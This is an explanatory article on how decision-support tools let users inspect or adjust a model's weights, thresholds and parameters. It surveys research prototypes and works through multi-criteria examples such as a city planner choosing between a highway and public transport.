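# User control over the model in algorithmic decision-support tools

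## What does it mean to adjust a model instead of inspecting it?

A decision-support tool is software that ranks, scores or recommends options while a person makes the final choice. A doctor may use one to judge which patients need a biopsy, a plant operator to learn which pump is about to fail, and a buyer to rank used cars. The tool contains a model, which is a formula or program that turns inputs (a blood test, a pressure reading, a price) into an output such as a score or a probability. The model's parameters are the numbers or functions that determine how inputs become outputs. In some models, a person sets the parameters by hand. In a learned model, a training procedure fits them to data, for example by finding the numbers that best reproduce the outcomes in earlier patients' records.

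Inspecting a model means seeing its inputs, weights or reasons without being able to change them. Adjusting a model means changing something inside it so that the tool computes its recommendations differently. The two are easy to confuse because they can use the same display. A bar chart of weights, for example, may let users change the weights, but usually it only shows them. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments on people who decide with AI assistance, describes the typical system as a closed loop that its end users cannot guide.

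Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, complained that business computing had done little for the way managers make decisions, and already wanted more interactive systems that would draw on a manager's judgment during the analysis. They built on Herbert Simon, who in 1960 had divided a decision into three stages: "intelligence" (searching for conditions that call for a decision), "design" (inventing and analysing possible courses of action) and "choice" (selecting one). Simon did not think the stages followed one another neatly, since designing an option can raise new questions of fact, each of which starts a smaller cycle of the same stages. Where people can write rules for all three stages, as in simple stock control, Gorry and Morton thought a computer could handle the whole decision. They saw the most promise for interactive systems where one or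 two stages are hard to reduce to rules. Choice is often one of these, because it depends on what the person wants as well as on what is true.

### One decision, handled four ways

Oral, Chawla and colleagues (2023), in *From Information to Choice*, a survey of visual decision tools, imagine a city planner who must choose between a new highway and better public transport. These are the alternatives. The factors on which the planner compares them are the criteria, and a priority weight is a number saying how much one criterion counts against the others. Suppose the tool holds the following values, invented for illustration, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is always better:

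| | Congestion relief | Low cost | Low environmental harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New highway | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Public transport | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The tool multiplies each value by its criterion's weight and adds up the results. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the highway gets 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.67. Public transport gets 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.16 = 0.61, so the tool recommends the highway.

If the planner can only inspect the model, she can see in the breakdown that 0.45 of the highway's 0.67 comes from congestion relief. She may well think congestion counts for too much, but the tool gives her no way to act on that.

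She can override the recommendation by rejecting or replacing that one output, without changing the model. If she picks public transport, the city gets its trams, but the scores are still 0.67 and 0.61, and the model will apply the same weights to the next project that comes through her office.

What-if analysis means changing a case's inputs to see how the unchanged model responds. The planner supposes that more frequent trains would raise public transport's congestion value from 0.6 to 0.8. Its score then rises to 0.71, which puts it first. Any congestion value above 0.72 would have been enough. This is useful to know, but it applies to a better train service than the one proposed. For the actual proposal, the tool still recommends the highway.

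Or she can adjust the model. She sets the weights to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so that the environment counts as much as congestion. Now the highway scores 0.36 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.56 and public transport scores 0.24 + 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.66. The recommendation switches to public transport, although nothing about either project has changed. A much smaller adjustment would have been enough. If she raises the environmental weight from 0.2 and keeps the other two in their original ratio of five to three, public transport takes the lead at about 0.27. A planner who saw only the two totals would not know that such a small change could reverse the recommendation.

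Weights are harder to set than the example suggests. Multi-criteria decision making, the branch of mathematics behind such scores, requires people to state their preferences as numbers, such as a weight of 0.4 for the environment. Brumar, Molnar and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Typology of Decision-Making Tasks for Visualization* that users can find this hard, and that for some problems even choosing the criteria is difficult.

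### What a person can change

Priority weights are one of several things a tool might let its users adjust. The table lists these from the surface of the tool inwards, and shows how far each change reaches and whether it needs retraining (fitting the model's parameters again).

| What the person changes | Cases it affects | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| The display | None: the recommendation stays the same | At once, on screen only |
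| A case's inputs | That case | At once, when the model runs again |
| A single output | That case | At once |
| Priority weights | Every case scored while the new weights stand | At once in a weighted sum; after retraining if a learned model has to absorb them |
| The decision threshold | Every case judged while the new threshold stands | At once |
| Learned parameters | Every case scored while the new values stand | At once if the person edits a value directly; after retraining if the edit is a condition on the fitting |
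| The choice of model | Every case scored with the new model | At once if that model is ready; otherwise after training |
| The training data, through feedback | Later cases | After retraining |

Filtering, highlighting and zooming change the display. Oral and colleagues call these "presentation" actions and distinguish them from "processing" actions, which include changes to a model or its parameters. An interface can make the two hard to tell apart. When a planner hides the cost column, the tool may still count cost, so that only the display changes. But it may instead drop cost from the sum, in which case she has set its weight to zero, perhaps without noticing.

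Changes to inputs can be sweeping and still leave the model alone. Gathani, Hulsebos and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Decision Making via Interactive What-If Analysis*, built SystemD, a tool for business users. In one demonstration on sales data, a user raises the number of marketing emails opened by every prospective customer by 40%. The predicted share of deals closed rises by 1.35 percentage points, to 43.24%. The user can make the same kind of change to a single customer. Either way SystemD reruns its learned model with the same parameters as before. (Correcting an input that was wrong in the first place uses the same machinery, but then the new output is a real recommendation for that case and no longer a hypothetical one.)

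The decision threshold is the score or probability above which the tool recommends action. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance system that warns an operator to replace a pump because its pressure fluctuates. The operator can override the warning by ignoring it, or she can raise the level of fluctuation that counts as a defect. She could then check whether the system would still have given a warning at the new level in past cases where it correctly predicted a failure.

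This example also complicates the middle column of the table, because a user can change the same threshold for one pump, for a week, or permanently. Herrmann reserves the word "intervention" for changes that lapse by themselves and calls lasting ones "reconfiguration". His scheme for case-by-case decisions includes rejecting or modifying one decision, changing data, thresholds or rules for the current case, trying out a change to explore its effects, and setting rules for certain types of future case. He prefers temporary changes partly because nobody has to remember to switch them back. So a tool that lets people move a threshold may give them control over one decision or over a policy, depending on how long the saved setting lasts.

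Some tools let users change the parameters a model has learned. *IDEA* (2026) turns a language model's judgments into an explicit statistical model. Users can add or remove factors during training and edit how strongly a factor counts. The model's raw coefficients are on a log-odds scale, which few people can read, so the framework expresses a factor's influence as the average change in probability when that factor switches from absent to present, taken over every combination of the other factors. *Editable XAI* (2026) works with decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no tests. Users can edit the tests and their cut-off values, and can accept all or part of the edits that an AI proposes. A cut-off inside a tree ("is the pressure above 140?") is a learned parameter that helps produce the prediction, whereas a decision threshold is applied afterwards to determine what to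 do about it.

Feedback on the training data is the most indirect way to adjust a model. *From Explainable to Interactive AI* (2024), a literature review, describes interactive machine learning, in which users make corrections and the system adapts. Its example is Google's Teachable Machine, which lets people who are not programmers train their own model. The user supplies examples and the training procedure determines which parameters change, so one correction among thousands may have almost no effect. Feedback can look the same to the user as an override. A button marked "wrong" may only discard one recommendation, which leaves the model unchanged, or it may also store the correction for the next round of training. *Unpacking Human-AI interactions* (2024) lists modifying a sample, modifying a model parameter and evaluating an outcome as separate patterns of interaction.

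The most systematic account of how such changes take effect is the "grammar" of what-if analysis in *PRAXA* (Gathani, Li and colleagues, 2025). It breaks down the what-if features in 134 papers on visual analytics and human-computer interaction from 2014 to 2024 into pairs of a user's action and a system's response. In "perturb → rerun", the user changes a value and the model computes again with everything else unchanged. In "constrain → optimize", the user sets a goal and some limits, and the system searches for inputs that meet them. In "reweight → retrain", the user changes how much each input counts and the system updates the model to match. Despite its name, this last pair may not require retraining. One of its examples is a tool that ranks cars by price, mileage and similar criteria, and if the ranking is a plain weighted sum like the planner's, the system only needs to recalculate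 the scores with the new weights.

Gathani and colleagues use "what-if analysis" for any hypothetical change, including changes to the model itself, so their counts cover both input and model changes. Changing inputs and rerunning appeared in 49.25% of the workflows, and changing model parameters and rerunning in 18.66%. End users could define the model themselves while using the tool in 0.75%, or a single paper. The papers were chosen because they were about what-if analysis, so these shares cannot be generalized to all decision-support tools. Some of the parameter changes also have little to do with making decisions. In one system, analysts alter the attention that a neural network gives to particular words in order to study the network. Still, in the grammar, input changes and parameter changes differ only in what the user perturbs. Whether the user knows what to do with a parameter depends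 a good deal on what it stands for.

### Facts and priorities

Some parameters estimate facts, such as how strongly a symptom predicts an illness. Others express priorities, such as how much a missed case matters compared with a false alarm. Both are numbers in a formula, and their sliders look alike, but evidence such as patient records can disprove only the factual estimates.

In *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, Simon divided the premises of a decision into factual ones and value ones. *Herbert A. Simon* (Simonsen, 1994) quotes Simon's example of a park foreman. The foreman's factual premises are budgets, work methods and unit costs. The value premises are standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreational use, and they come from legislation and society.

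SystemD shows how easily the two can be confused. It displays the "importance" of each sales activity as a bar, which for some predictions is a coefficient from the fitted model. In the sales example, meetings ranked among the three least important activities. A manager who believes that meetings ought to matter more might want to lengthen that bar. Doing so would make a claim about how customers behave that the sales records could disprove, whereas no such records could disprove the planner's 0.4 for the environment.

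Medicine has the clearest worked example, because the prediction and the priority are separate numbers. A model estimates the probability p that a patient has a disease. Let P be the benefit of treating someone who has it, and L the loss from treating someone who does not. Treatment is worthwhile when p × P is greater than (1 − p) × L, which *Decision curve analysis revisited* rearranges to p > L / (L + P). If P is nine times L, the threshold for treatment is 1/10.

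Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use the formula to work backwards from a risk threshold to the value judgment it implies. A doctor who would order a prostate biopsy at a 10% risk of aggressive cancer is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the ratio at a 20% threshold as four to one. A man with an estimated risk of 12% would therefore have the biopsy under the first threshold but not the second, even though the model's estimate is the same. Vickers and colleagues think such differences are reasonable, since a younger patient with children at school may want any dangerous tumour found early, while an older one may mainly want to avoid an invasive procedure.

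Adjusting the wrong parameter can still produce the right recommendations. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's predictions by ten, so that a man with a 40% risk is told his risk is 4% and declines the biopsy. This keeps the patients in the right order of risk but makes the probabilities wrong. A doctor who could change only the threshold might notice the missed cancers and lower it from 10% to 1%. The recommendations would then be correct, but the model would still understate every risk, and the threshold would now imply that a missed cancer is 99 times worse than a needless biopsy, which the doctor never believed.

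A threshold depends on facts as well as priorities. In another example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If the two harms are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only when the risk of a heart attack is above 10%. At 10%, the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point, which balances the side effect. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth instead, the threshold would fall to 5%, even though the priorities hadn't changed. The highway's 0.2 for low environmental harm also combines facts and priorities. An engineer can estimate the emissions and the lost woodland, but somebody still has to decide how much of each makes a 0.2.

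## How many decision tools let people adjust the model?

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the decision-support tools people use at work let them adjust the model. Researchers have instead reviewed published prototypes and experiments, and the share they found to allow adjustment ranges from almost none to about 60%. Much of that variation depends on who the users are and what the reviewers counted as a change to the model.

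### The 27 tools that support a choice

Oral and colleagues made the most detailed count. They searched the main visualization journals and conferences, and CHI, a large human-computer interaction conference, for full papers from any year with "decision" in the title or abstract. They removed papers in which the word referred to a designer's or an algorithm's decisions and papers that proposed no visualization tool, which left 88. In 60 of these, the authors claimed that their tool supports decision making.

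Only 27 of the 60 tools support what Simon called "choice", which at a minimum means showing the user some alternatives. The other 33 help people explore data. MatchPad, for example, shows sports coaches statistics and events during a match. This may well help a coach decide better, but MatchPad does not present options to choose from.

Oral and colleagues scored the 27 tools on how fully they show alternatives, criteria and preferences (their term for priority weights), and on how much users can change these elements. The visibility score ranges from 0 to 12, with 4 points for each element a tool shows fully and 2 for each it shows partly. The flexibility score has the same range, with one point for each of four ways that users can change each element. "Presentation" means changing the display, such as by filtering, and "mapping" means switching to another kind of chart. "Input" means adding,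 editing or deleting the element itself, and "processing" means modifying or adding a function that operates on it.

Two coders first scored the same ten tools independently. Their agreement was only 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. They tightened the guidelines, scored ten different tools and reached 0.81, after which one coder scored the rest. A lead coder then reviewed everything, but had already seen the earlier scores, so the review was not independent. The coders worked from the papers, figures, videos and any online versions of the tools they could find. Some papers described their tools in so little detail that the coders could grade visibility only as "yes", "partly" or "no".

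The table gives the number of tools, out of 27, that offer each feature.

| | Fully visible | Presentation | Mapping | Input | Processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | 27 | 21 | Most | 11 | 1 |
| Criteria | 20 | 25 | Most | 9 | 0 |
| Preferences | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

The total scores are a poor guide to how much control a user has over the model, because a tool gains one point for letting the user highlight an alternative, the same as for letting her set the weights. Oral and colleagues themselves warn that the scores only count features, and that too many features can get in the way.

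Some of the 20 tools without visible preferences may have no weights to show. A tool that puts investments side by side in a table, for example, can leave all the weighing to the user. Only five of the 27 tools use AI or machine learning to help with the choice, so most have no learned model to adjust.

### Setting a weight and changing the formula

The "processing" column understates users' control over the model, because the coders put changes to the value of a weight under "input". In the "processing" column, only one of the 27 tools, FairSight, lets users modify the functions that produce the alternatives (they can pick a different ranking algorithm). No tool lets them modify the functions that produce criteria or preferences.

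If the city planner raises the environmental weight from 0.2 to 0.4, that is "input". If she replaces the weighted sum with a different rule, such as one that rejects any project scoring below 0.3 for low environmental harm, that is "processing". The new rule would reject the highway, which scores 0.2, however much congestion it relieved. A weighted sum cannot express this rule because it lets a good value on one criterion make up for a bad value on another. Both the new weight and the new rule adjust the model.

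Seven tools let users set weights: AHP Treemaps, LiteVis, Podium, ReACH, SRVis, WeightLifter and Zooids. With FairSight, that makes eight of the 27 tools, or 30%. The coding scheme can hide differences in how users control the weights. Podium, for example, infers weights from a ranking that the user makes by hand, then lets the user edit them. These weights are learned parameters, but the scheme codes changing them as "input", the same as if the user had typed in every weight from the start.

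The seven tools that let users set weights are also the seven that fully show them. So "inspect but not adjust" is the wrong description for priority weights in this sample: wherever users can fully see the weights, they can change them. The phrase fits the formulas much better. A user of LiteVis or WeightLifter can see how the weights add up to a score and can alter each weight, but she cannot replace the sum with another rule. It also fits most of the five tools with AI or machine learning. These include a neural network that predicts sequences of events and a probabilistic model that proposes cancer treatments, and Oral and colleagues report that most of the five do not let users change the model's parameters. (The exceptions are presumably Podium and FairSight.)

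Twenty tools fully show their criteria, and nine let users add or edit them. Some flood-management tools let the user change the water velocity for all the alternatives, but this is what-if analysis rather than model adjustment.

Oral and colleagues found that most of the tools assumed expert users and gave them little flexibility. Two of the few tools built for novices, ReACH and Zooids, were highly flexible. In Zooids, small robots on a table represent the candidates and the criteria, and the user turns a criterion's robot to set how strongly that criterion attracts the candidates.

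The search probably missed some adjustable tools. LineUp, which ranks items on several attributes, does not have "decision" in its title or abstract. ValueCharts, an early tool for multi-criteria choices, appeared at a conference outside the search. *Towards Understanding Decision Problems As a Goal of Visualization Design* (Cibulski and Bruckner, 2025) mentions RankASco, which ranks apartments by user-specified preferences and is also not among the 27. Tools like these are the most likely to have weights, so 30% may be too low even for research prototypes.

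There seems to be no later count, and Cibulski and Bruckner still cite the 27 tools in their review of the field. Researchers have kept building adjustable tools. *CritLens* (2026), for example, describes a system for comparing options through their reviews. Its six design requirements include adjustable weights, with immediate feedback on how each change affects the ranking. But *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid* (Kale, 2025), which used decision theory to compare the situations in which visualization supports decisions, concluded that researchers have paid too little attention to utility, roughly how much each outcome is worth to the person deciding.

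### Experiments with AI advice

Few of the 27 tools contain a learned model, so they are weak evidence about control over AI predictions. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (Gomez et al., 2025) reviewed experiments in which people completed a whole decision task on a screen with help from an AI system. Its search of five databases, covering 2013 to June 2023, returned 3,770 papers, of which 105 met the review's criteria. Some experiments gave different groups different ways of interacting with the AI. The reviewers coded each way separately, which produced 131 interaction sequences.

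In 67 of the sequences (51%), participants saw the AI's answer together with the case. In 28, they made their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. In 25, they had to ask for an answer or for more information. The categories overlap because one sequence can contain several patterns.

Participants in these experiments could often inspect supporting information, such as an explanation or a confidence value, along with the AI's answer. This information appeared in 81% of the sequences that showed the AI's answer immediately and in 68% of those where participants made their own judgment first.

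Gomez and colleagues found only nine "user-guided interactive adjustments", about 7% of the sequences, and even these give people less control than the name suggests. In five, participants changed some inputs and the system computed a new output, which is also what-if analysis. In one of these experiments, they could alter the details of a case and see how the prediction of reoffending changed. In the other four, the system collected feedback for later improvement, which does not give the participant a new recommendation for the current case. In one of them, participants labelled short texts by what the writer wanted, after seeing the AI's labels, and their corrections could be used to retrain the model.

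So none of the nine is a clear example of someone changing a weight, a threshold or a learned parameter and then deciding with the adjusted model. One of the five may still be an example, because Gomez and colleagues chose not to classify the modifications in more detail. Their 7% is best read as an upper limit for immediate adjustment of the model.

Three of the nine cases were in healthcare and none was in finance and business, which accounted for 15 of the 108 decision tasks. With numbers this small, the difference may be due to chance.

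The sample consists of experiments, and 39 of the 105 had no working model to adjust because the researchers simulated the AI, either by scripting its answers or by having a hidden person supply them. The count is therefore a better guide to what researchers have tested than to what developers have built. However, the search terms included interaction design, which should have favoured systems that give users more to do.

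Reviews of research on explanations found much the same. *Human-XAI Interaction* (Chromik and Butz, 2021) examined 91 publications on interfaces that explain an AI system's behaviour. It lists 68 publications under seven purposes of interaction, including nine under "control", where the user steers the system towards the behaviour she wants.

Even some of these nine tools explain the model in one place and have users change it in another. Tools for experts usually leave the changes to a separate program, such as a programming environment. Some tools for novices put the controls next to the explanation. One, designed for criminal justice, lets users move the model's decision thresholds to reflect their own beliefs about fairness. The count of nine is slightly low because Chromik and Butz put most recommender systems under another purpose, including some that users can steer. They searched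 in December 2020 and covered only human-computer interaction venues in one publisher's library.

*From Explainable to Interactive AI* looked specifically for interactions that users start deliberately and with some understanding of their effect, which should have made it more likely to find adjustable systems. It still found only "a handful of studies" in which people could modify how the AI works. It also reports that most research on active interaction concerned low-risk areas such as education, leisure and sports.

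### People who do get control

The people who build models have far more control. Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, coded 184 papers presented at the IEEE VIS visualization conference between 2016 and 2025. The papers describe interactive visual tools for developing, evaluating or using machine-learning models. For each one, the reviewers recorded whether people went on to change anything after they had learned something from the display:

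| What the paper reports | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Users made a change inside the tool | 60.3% |
| Users made a change outside the tool, for example in code | 12.5% |
| The authors only envisioned a change | 12.0% |
| No change | 15.2% |

In the papers in the last two rows, 27.2% of the total, no one makes a change based on what they learn. That share is surprisingly large for tools used mainly by developers, though a developer who learns something from a display can usually act on it in the code later, which a doctor or a city planner can rarely do.

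Xing and colleagues also counted what people changed in the 118 papers where the tool was used to steer a model's development. These papers make up 64% of the 184, although the survey also gives the share as 80%. People most often adjusted hyperparameters (39 cases), which are settings, such as the learning rate, that control how training fits the model's parameters. They changed the features, or input variables, in 28 cases, selected different data samples in 25 and edited data in 20. Changes to the model's structure, its training objective or the type of algorithm were less common, at roughly 10 to 15 papers each. Nearly all of these changes require retraining.

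The 60.3% figure cannot be applied to decision-support tools. Xing and colleagues excluded papers in which people use machine learning and visualization to solve a problem in another field, which would rule out many tools for doctors or planners. They also required some human involvement in the machine-learning work, which favours tools that let people take action.

Their figures for changes over time are approximate but more relevant to end users, the people who work with a finished model. Tools that serve only to develop models fell from about 80% of the papers in 2016–18 to about 50% in 2022–25. Tools for using a finished model rose from about 10% to about 30%, and end users became a much more common audience. In many of these newer tools, people type a prompt, look at the result and revise the prompt. This lets them influence the output by changing the model's input, but they can't change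 its parameters this way.

Experimental recommender systems give users more direct control. These systems suggest items such as films, songs or news articles, usually based on a profile of the user's tastes. Al-Hazwani, Alahmadi and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction Tasks for Explainable Recommender Systems*, studied 23 systems that combine explanations with a visual display and interaction. In 14 of them (61%), the user's actions change the underlying model and therefore the next recommendations. NewsViz users, for example, can enlarge or shrink the areas of a diagram that represents their interests. Filtering, by contrast, mainly changed the display.

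This review also selected for interaction, so its sample excluded recommenders that people could only look at. The category of effects on the model covers quite different actions. Adjusting a weight directly specifies what the user wants, whereas the algorithm has to infer what should change from a click on "like". Users often adjust a description of their own tastes, on which they are the best authority. A doctor has no such authority over how strongly a blood test predicts cancer, so the 61% doesn't indicate how many medical tools would let her change the weight given to that test.

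Everyday recommenders seem to give users much less control than experimental ones. Keck, Freller and colleagues (2026), in *A Design Space and Exploration Tool for Visual Interfaces in Recommender Systems*, observe that the interfaces of everyday recommenders often appear as black boxes that users find difficult to understand or influence.

### Commercial products

The evidence on products is limited. Oral and colleagues cite an earlier study in which decision makers in organizations named 940 commercial tools. According to that study, none was a visualization tool made for decision making that they could use in their work. This finding does not show whether they could change a weight or a threshold in any of the tools.

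Cibulski and Bruckner, by contrast, write that commercial systems are usually available for routine professional decisions, such as placing a company's orders, and that visualization researchers therefore give these decisions less attention. Both accounts can be true, since a purchasing system can recommend an order without being a visualization tool. But if Cibulski and Bruckner are right, the prototype counts are weakest as evidence about the decisions that professionals make most often.

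Software built for formal multi-criteria methods is probably more adjustable than the research prototypes, because a weighted sum, for example, cannot produce a ranking until someone supplies the weights. Oral and colleagues mention reviews of such software but did not classify the software itself.

It is harder to guess how many products with learned models let people adjust them, because the vendor can fit the parameters and set the threshold before the customer sees the tool. A hospital might be able to change that threshold when it installs the software, while the doctors who use it cannot. None of these reviews has figures on how often either happens.

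## How do tools let people change priorities while they choose?

A tool that has users set priorities before it ranks the options assumes that they know their priorities in advance. *Visual Analysis for Multi Attribute Choice* (Cibulski, 2024), a dissertation based on close work with real decision-makers, describes choices in which people form their preferences gradually as they choose. A city planner, for example, may not know how much she cares about a wood until she sees how much traffic the city would have to accept to save it. She then needs a way to change her initial priorities. In the few tools that allow this, she may have to enter a number or a range of numbers, rank a few examples, or choose an algorithm, or she may move directly from one compromise to another.

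### Setting the weights directly

In *ValueCharts* (2004), Carenini and Lloyd presented a tool in which people change priority weights by dragging them. It scores each alternative with a weighted sum:

v = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ is a raw value, such as the distance to a park, v₁ is a function that converts it to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and w₁ is the weight. The weights add up to 1.

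Carenini and Lloyd's example is a person choosing a house. She gives location 0.7 and amenities 0.3. Within location, she splits the weight between neighbourhood (0.4) and distance from a park (0.6), and within amenities between the deck (0.8) and the porch (0.2). Multiplying along the branches gives final weights of 0.28, 0.42, 0.24 and 0.06. House A has values of 0.6, 0.9, 0.25 and 0.6 on the four criteria, so it scores 0.168 + 0.378 + 0.06 + 0.036 = 0.642. House B is in the best neighbourhood and has a bigger deck, but it is further from a park and has no porch. Its values of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0 give it 0.736. (Carenini and Lloyd print 0.766, apparently an arithmetic slip.)

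Each criterion appears on screen as a column whose width represents its weight. When the buyer widens a column by dragging its edge, the tool immediately recalculates the other weights and every house's total. The display also works for public indexes. Carenini and Lloyd load data for 34 countries from the United Nations' Human Development Index, which officially gives income, education and life expectancy a third of the weight each. A reader who thinks education should count for more can widen that column and see which countries move up.

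A weight in this model measures how much the buyer would gain by going from the worst value of a criterion to the best, compared with doing the same on the other criteria. A slider labelled "importance" would hide this meaning. Her weight of 0.42 for park distance covers the range from 5 km to 0 km. If every house on the market is within 1 km of a park and she resets the scale to run from 1 km to 0 km, the best possible improvement is a fifth as large, so the weight should fall to 0.084 before she rescales all four weights to add up to 1. She likes parks as much as before, but the houses now differ much less in their distance from one. Somebody who sets the slider by how much she likes parks will give the criterion far too much weight.

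*LineUp* (Gratzl, Lex and colleagues, 2013) is a ranking tool with similar controls. Users choose which attributes to combine, change the weights by dragging columns, and compare the resulting rankings side by side. They can also run what-if analysis on the inputs to see which of an item's attributes would have to change for it to rank higher. In a qualitative study, participants solved complex ranking tasks quickly.

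*An Empirical Evaluation of Interactive Visualizations for Preferential Choice* (Bautista and Carenini, 2008) tested a later version of ValueCharts on 20 students, ten with a horizontal layout and ten with a vertical one. An experimenter first guided each student through building a model for choosing a hotel in Vancouver. The students then made prescribed changes, such as raising one weight by a given amount, and answered questions about the result. They got 97.4% of the tasks right. Students with the vertical layout were faster on eight of the nine types of task, but the difference in speed between the layouts was not statistically significant.

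The test showed that people with no training in decision analysis can learn to adjust the weights within an hour. It did not compare ValueCharts with rival tools, because Bautista and Carenini had already done so against a list of tasks and judged ValueCharts 30% more effective. In this part of the study the students were told what to change, so the results are weak evidence of whether they could have found suitable weights by themselves. Bajracharya, Carenini and colleagues (2018) list two evaluations against task lists and two user studies of ValueCharts, which is more testing than most such tools get.

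Users of these tools can change every weight, but they cannot replace the weighted sum. In the later ValueCharts, they can also change the functions that convert raw values to the 0–1 scale.

### Seeing how far the weights can move

A slider shows the ranking for one set of weights at a time. At the planner's original weights (0.5 for congestion relief, 0.3 for low cost and 0.2 for low environmental harm), the highway leads by only 0.06, and a slightly higher environmental weight reverses the result.

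Suppose she moves an amount d of weight from congestion to the environment. The highway's score falls by 0.9d on congestion and rises by 0.2d on the environment, a net loss of 0.7d. Public transport's score falls by 0.6d and rises by 0.8d, a net gain of 0.2d. The highway's lead of 0.06 therefore shrinks by 0.9d, and disappears when d = 0.06 / 0.9, or about 0.067. The two projects tie at weights of about 0.433, 0.3 and 0.267, and any further shift toward the environment puts public transport first.

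The margin depends on which criterion gives up the weight:

| Where the extra environmental weight comes from | Shift that produces a tie | Environmental weight at the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 0.067 | 0.267 |
| Congestion and cost equally | 0.075 | 0.275 |
| Cost | 0.086 | 0.286 |

Hardly anyone could explain why the environment deserves a weight of 0.2 rather than 0.27. If the planner knows that the answer depends on this difference, she can think harder about it, collect better data or tell the council that the choice is close. In other cases, knowing the margin can settle a disagreement. Two colleagues who want environmental weights of 0.15 and 0.25 both get the highway if they keep the weights of congestion and cost at a ratio of five to three, so they don't need to agree on an environmental weight.

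*WeightLifter* (Pajer, Streit and colleagues, 2016) extended this idea from single shifts to whole regions of weights, for decisions with up to ten criteria. According to *Recent Research Advances on Interactive Machine Learning* (Jiang, Liu and Chen, 2018), the tool draws a large random sample of weight combinations and uses it to divide the space of possible weights into regions by the ranking they produce. Because people can't visualize a ten-dimensional space, the tool displays slices of it, with a vertical axis for changes in a single weight and a triangle for trade-offs among three. Users can see where the ranking is stable and where a small change in the weights would alter it. They can also rule out weights they find implausible, for example by setting a minimum for one criterion, and remove alternatives that never rank high enough under the remaining weights.

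With three criteria, a triangle can show every possible set of weights, and the planner's case can be worked out exactly. The highway ranks first in 3/7 of the triangle (43%) and public transport in 4/7 (57%), so the recommended project, the highway, loses under most weightings. It may still be the right choice, because the triangle includes extreme views she would never hold, such as caring only about cost.

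Her own limits on the weights are more informative. Public transport wins if she is sure that the environment deserves more than a third of the weight, and the highway wins if she is sure it deserves less than a seventh, however she splits the rest between congestion and cost. Between those values, the result depends on that split. A planner may therefore be able to choose an option without deciding on exact weights.

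WeightLifter lets users change the weights and the range they consider plausible, but it analyzes only uncertainty about the weights. If an engineer had overestimated the highway's congestion value by 0.12, correcting the value would also make the two projects tie at the original weights, but a map of the weights wouldn't show this.

Pajer and colleagues demonstrated WeightLifter on an automotive engineering problem and collected comments from users of a deployed version and from decision-makers in several fields. They report that the tool made the work more efficient and people more aware of the uncertainty in their decisions. The evidence for both is qualitative, with no measured times or error rates.

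### Working out the weights from a ranking

Many people can say which of two options they prefer but not how much each criterion contributed. In *Podium*, Wall, Das and colleagues give the example of a buyer who prefers a Toyota Camry to a Honda Civic but cannot quantify how much fuel economy, horsepower and price each matter. They suspect that such people, when given sliders, adjust the weights until a favourite ranks first.

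In Podium, the user gives a partial ranking instead. She drags a few rows of a table into her preferred order and presses a button. The tool infers weights that fit this order as closely as possible and shows them as bars. When she presses a second button, it uses the weights to rank the whole table. If she has marked fewer than five rows, Podium adds neighbouring rows and treats their existing order as her judgment too.

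The method behind it is Ranking SVM, a version of the support vector machine, which separates two classes of data with the widest possible gap. It looks for a list of weights w that solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C × (the sum of all slacks ξᵢⱼ)

subject to w·(xᵢ − xⱼ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0, for every pair in which the user ranked i above j

xᵢ is the list of option i's values, so w·(xᵢ − xⱼ) is the difference between the scores of options i and j. The target is a difference of at least 1 for every pair. For pairs below that, the slack ξᵢⱼ measures the shortfall, and C sets the penalty for it. The first term keeps the weights small, since otherwise the solver could widen every difference by scaling up all the weights.

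A small case shows what can go wrong. Leave out cost, and suppose that the planner has added a scheme for bus lanes, again with invented values:

| | Congestion relief | Low environmental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Public transport | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| New highway | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Bus lanes | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If the planner tells the tool only that public transport is better than the highway, the tool has to fit its weights to the difference between their values, which is (−0.3, 0.6). With a high C, the smallest weights that produce a gap of 1 are −0.67 for congestion relief and 1.33 for low environmental harm. The negative weight means that the tool now lowers a project's score for relieving congestion. The planner never suggested this. It happens because the highway, the only project she has rejected, relieves congestion better than public transport does.

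Now she ranks public transport first, the highway second and bus lanes third. With a high C, the weights are 6.67 and 5, or 0.57 and 0.43 when scaled to add up to 1. The projects score 0.69, 0.60 and 0.51, in the order she wanted. But any congestion weight between 0.50 and 0.67 would have produced the same order. Ranking SVM produces 0.57 because that weight spaces the scores evenly, so we learn nothing more about the planner from the exact value.

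The result also depends on the penalty, C. With C = 1, the same three judgments give weights of 0.6 and 0, and the highway comes first. Weights that satisfy all three judgments exist, but they are large, and the penalty is too low for the solver to select them. So when the tool breaks part of a user's ranking, she cannot conclude that it was impossible to satisfy.

Some rankings don't fit any set of weights. For example, a compromise project with values of 0.75 and 0.5 would be halfway between the highway and public transport. Its score would be halfway between theirs whatever the weights, so it could never beat both. If the planner puts it first anyway, the two constraints contradict each other and their slacks must add up to at least 2. Podium will still return some weights, because Wall and colleagues thought that getting no model would frustrate people. Yet her ranking is reasonable if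 she dislikes projects that do badly on any criterion, a preference that a weighted sum cannot express.

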